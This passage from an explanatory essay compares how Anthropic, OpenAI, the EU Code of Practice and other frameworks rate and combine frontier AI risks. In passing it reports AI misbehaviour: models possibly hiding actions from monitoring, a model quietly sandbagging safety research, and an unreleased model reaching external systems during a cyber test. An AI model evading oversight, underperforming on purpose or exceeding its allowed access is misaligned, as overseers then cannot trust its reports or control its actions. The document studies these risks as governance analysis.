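The formula is sound, and it makes clear which judgements matter. But words have to be turned into numbers before they can be multiplied, and the result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Suppose "somewhat low" means 30%, "low" 10% and "very low" 1%, and harm is measured as a fraction of a full catastrophe. The three products are then 0.01, 0.003 and 0.01, and the total is equivalent to a 2.3% chance of a full catastrophe. If the words instead mean 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the total is 0.03%. Both readings keep the words in the same order, but the first total is about 77 times the second, which could change whether a decision maker accepts the risk.

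The parts also share a premise, since much of the argument relies on the claim that current models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do from Anthropic's monitoring. If that is true, the fact that nobody has seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it, but if it is false, several ratings are too low at once. With the first set of numbers, the total rises from 2.3% to 15% if safeguards would fail half the time against all three kinds and the likelihood of the second kind is "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic acknowledges that one form of misbehaviour, a model quietly putting less effort into safety research, is inherently hard to detect.

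### When the rating changed

According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revised a rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding that a safety filter had been missing for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filter was missing on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Anthropic now rates the risk in February as "low", not "very low" as it reported at the time.

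The February report overlooked those platforms as a source of risk, so their contribution counted as zero. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. More importantly, it now thinks other gaps it doesn't know about are more likely, which is a reason to be less certain of every rating, including those with no known problems.

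The size of the revision is also unclear. The February risk might have been ten times higher than Anthropic thought, or only slightly higher, just enough to cross the boundary between the two words.

Outside reviewers can question the ratings too. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about automated research and development, partly using material that Anthropic hadn't published. It concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe was very low. That is a reason to have less confidence in the claim, though it is not evidence that the risk is high. According to rud.is, Anthropic was noticeably less sure of its "low" rating for this risk by August. Its best tests had saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer measure further progress.

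In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) was at first sceptical of these reports but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed so much that it did not have to. The disclosure about contractor platforms is a good example. A company that published only its final ratings could have changed one word in them without explaining why.

### Verdicts by comparison

Anthropic sometimes shortens its assessment of a new model by comparing it with one it has already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated as a very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning properties in the alignment tests. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus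 5*.

Such a comparison works well if the new model is no more dangerous than the old one in any respect, because the measurements then don't need to be combined: no choice of weights could make the new model worse. "Not more capable overall" is a weaker claim, since a model can be less capable overall and still be better at the one thing that matters for a certain kind of harm. In its August report, Anthropic described an internal model as more capable than Claude Mythos 5 in some areas, less capable in others, and slightly more capable overall. Both uses of "overall" depend on unstated weights, and weights that suit a comparison of usefulness may not suit a comparison of danger.

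The rating in the Opus 5 verdict also covers a range of risk levels, so the risk can rise without changing the rating. With Mythos Preview, the risk went up but the rating stayed "very low". If Anthropic compares each model only with the one before, small increases could add up, as with the modifications to a nuclear plant. Periodic risk reports partly address this because they reassess the total risk. The August report, which covered the period before Opus 5 was released, rated misalignment risk "low".

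### OpenAI's thresholds and vetoes

OpenAI relies more on the separate thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. A low score in one area, such as biology, does not relax the safeguards in another, such as those against cyber attacks. Whether the safeguards are sufficient is a matter of judgement.

A result from one kind of test can also stop work that has little to do with that test. In August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during an internal cyber test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its safety rules. It did not need the model's biology results to make these decisions.

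The September guidelines on training give the veto to people instead of tests. Suppose four managers can each stop a run, and each has a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw. If they would miss it for unrelated reasons, at least one notices it 94% of the time. But they all read the same documents, so if the flaw is in something those documents omit, such as Anthropic's contractor platforms, all four may miss it. As with tests, each extra veto also makes a false alarm more likely.

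The guidelines specify who may say no, but a manager with mixed results still has to decide which results are bad enough to justify it. Feakins and colleagues also object in general to dividing a safety case by stage, such as early training and deployment. A choice made in training can create a hazard that appears only in use, and the people writing each case may assume that the other case covers it. OpenAI's later plan to review a model before employees use it, and again before the public does, covers more stages, but it will answer this objection only if someone also checks how the stages affect one another.

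OpenAI also has to satisfy legal requirements. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models covered by a Californian law on frontier AI and by the EU's AI Act. It treats the Californian law's catastrophic risks and the AI Act's systemic risks as one group. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the danger is that they might get around oversight.

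### What rules and standards ask for

The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to estimate each risk but accepts several forms of estimate. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list them: a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution, or another adequate format. The estimates may be numbers, words or a mixture of the two. The Code's own examples are:

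- a word, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a pair of words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high"
- a pair of ranges, one for the probability in per cent and one for the damage in euros

Suppose a developer rates manipulation as "moderate", rates biological weapons as unlikely but high-impact, and gives cyber attacks a 2–5% chance of causing €10–50 million of damage. The expected loss from cyber attacks is then between €0.2 million and €2.5 million. The developer also has to judge the overall risk, but the other two ratings can't be added to this figure until someone converts them into money, and the Code gives no method for doing that.

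Companies' own frameworks do little to fill this gap. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international standards on managing risk. The companies often did not state explicitly how a test result translates into a likelihood and a severity. They were usually clearer about who decides. At Anthropic, for example, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the final decision on whether certain measures were sufficient. The paper recommends that future standards require developers to explain how they combine results from several methods.

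Ziosi and colleagues found the same gap in how developers assess total risk. Developers generally decide whether each risk is acceptable, but often don't state how they would combine the risks or what total would be acceptable. At some companies, crossing a risk threshold means stopping development or not releasing the model, while at others it means adding safeguards. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, so every manufacturer has to meet the same limit.

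More general frameworks for assessing AI, which also cover risks such as discrimination and a lack of transparency, face the same problem. Four features of such a framework affect the final verdict:

- what it counts as a risk, and whether benefits can offset it
- whether the rule for combining risks depends on what the AI is for
- whether it puts numbers on the separate risks
- how much guidance it gives on combining them

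Of twelve frameworks from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and research institutes around the world, six help assessors put numbers on at least some risks, but only four give a definite rule for combining them. Two use the highest risk as the overall risk, one takes an average, and one adds some points and subtracts others.

The numbers mostly come from verbal scales. In one framework, "little to no impact" on people's rights scores 1 point and "moderate" scores 2, so the total depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. Subtracting points for safeguards can also give the same score to systems with different risks. A system with 30 points of risk and 20 points for safeguards scores 10, the same as a system with 10 points of risk and no safeguards, but the first is far more dangerous if the safeguards fail.

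None of the four rules adjusts its weights to the AI's use, although the right weights depend on that use. A sticker may be enough to tell drivers that an AI estimated their car's charging time, but doctors who use an AI to classify strokes need detailed information about when it is unreliable. Frameworks without a formula can account for such differences, but two assessors may then reach different verdicts on the same system.

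A regulator could get some of the benefits of both approaches by publishing standard weights for each field, such as medicine or banking, and requiring developers to justify any departure from them. Shared lists of technical faults and tests would make the inputs easier to compare. This would suit an AI built for a single task, but it is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single use when its developer assesses it.

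### Should one unacceptable risk decide the whole?

Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether some limits should hold however strong the results are elsewhere. Under the EU Code, a developer has to find each risk acceptable as well as the overall risk, which suggests that they should. One good reason is that if strong results elsewhere can outweigh a limit, a company under pressure to release a model has a strong incentive to look for such results. It can also choose what counts as an offset after seeing them. Another reason is that an offset may be worthless for the worst harms. Fewer medical errors would not compensate the victims of a biological attack, and no later improvement to the model could undo the attack.

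The argument for allowing trade-offs between risks is that refusing a system also has consequences. Suppose an AI assistant already in use causes 50 serious medical injuries and 4 serious leaks of private records a year. A new version would cause 10 injuries and 6 leaks, but the limit for leaks is 5. Applying that limit strictly would keep the old version in use, resulting in 40 more injuries a year. Reducing one risk can also increase another. A developer who stores every conversation can catch more criminals, but has more private information that could leak. If no version meets both limits, the developer has to accept more of one risk to reduce the other, or release nothing. The principle that a new system should be "globally at least equivalent" to an old one allows this trade-off.

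Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "unacceptable". If a regulator set a limit after considering the benefits, the alternatives and the other risks, a developer who weighs them again is counting them twice, and the limit should be binding. If the limit is only a point at which a risk needs more attention, crossing it should lead to safeguards and a new assessment. Many developers' thresholds are of this second kind. In the medical assistant example, the right decision therefore depends on why the limit for leaks is 5, which readers can't learn from a document that gives only the limit.

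A strict rule is easiest to defend for irreversible catastrophes, because a mistaken approval could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken refusal usually causes only some delay. For smaller and more familiar harms, it is reasonable to trade one measurement against another if the developer states the exchange rate before seeing the results and somebody else checks it.

Whichever answer a developer chooses, someone still has to check the total risk, because risks that are each acceptable on their own can add up to too much, as the five kinds of vehicle fire did.
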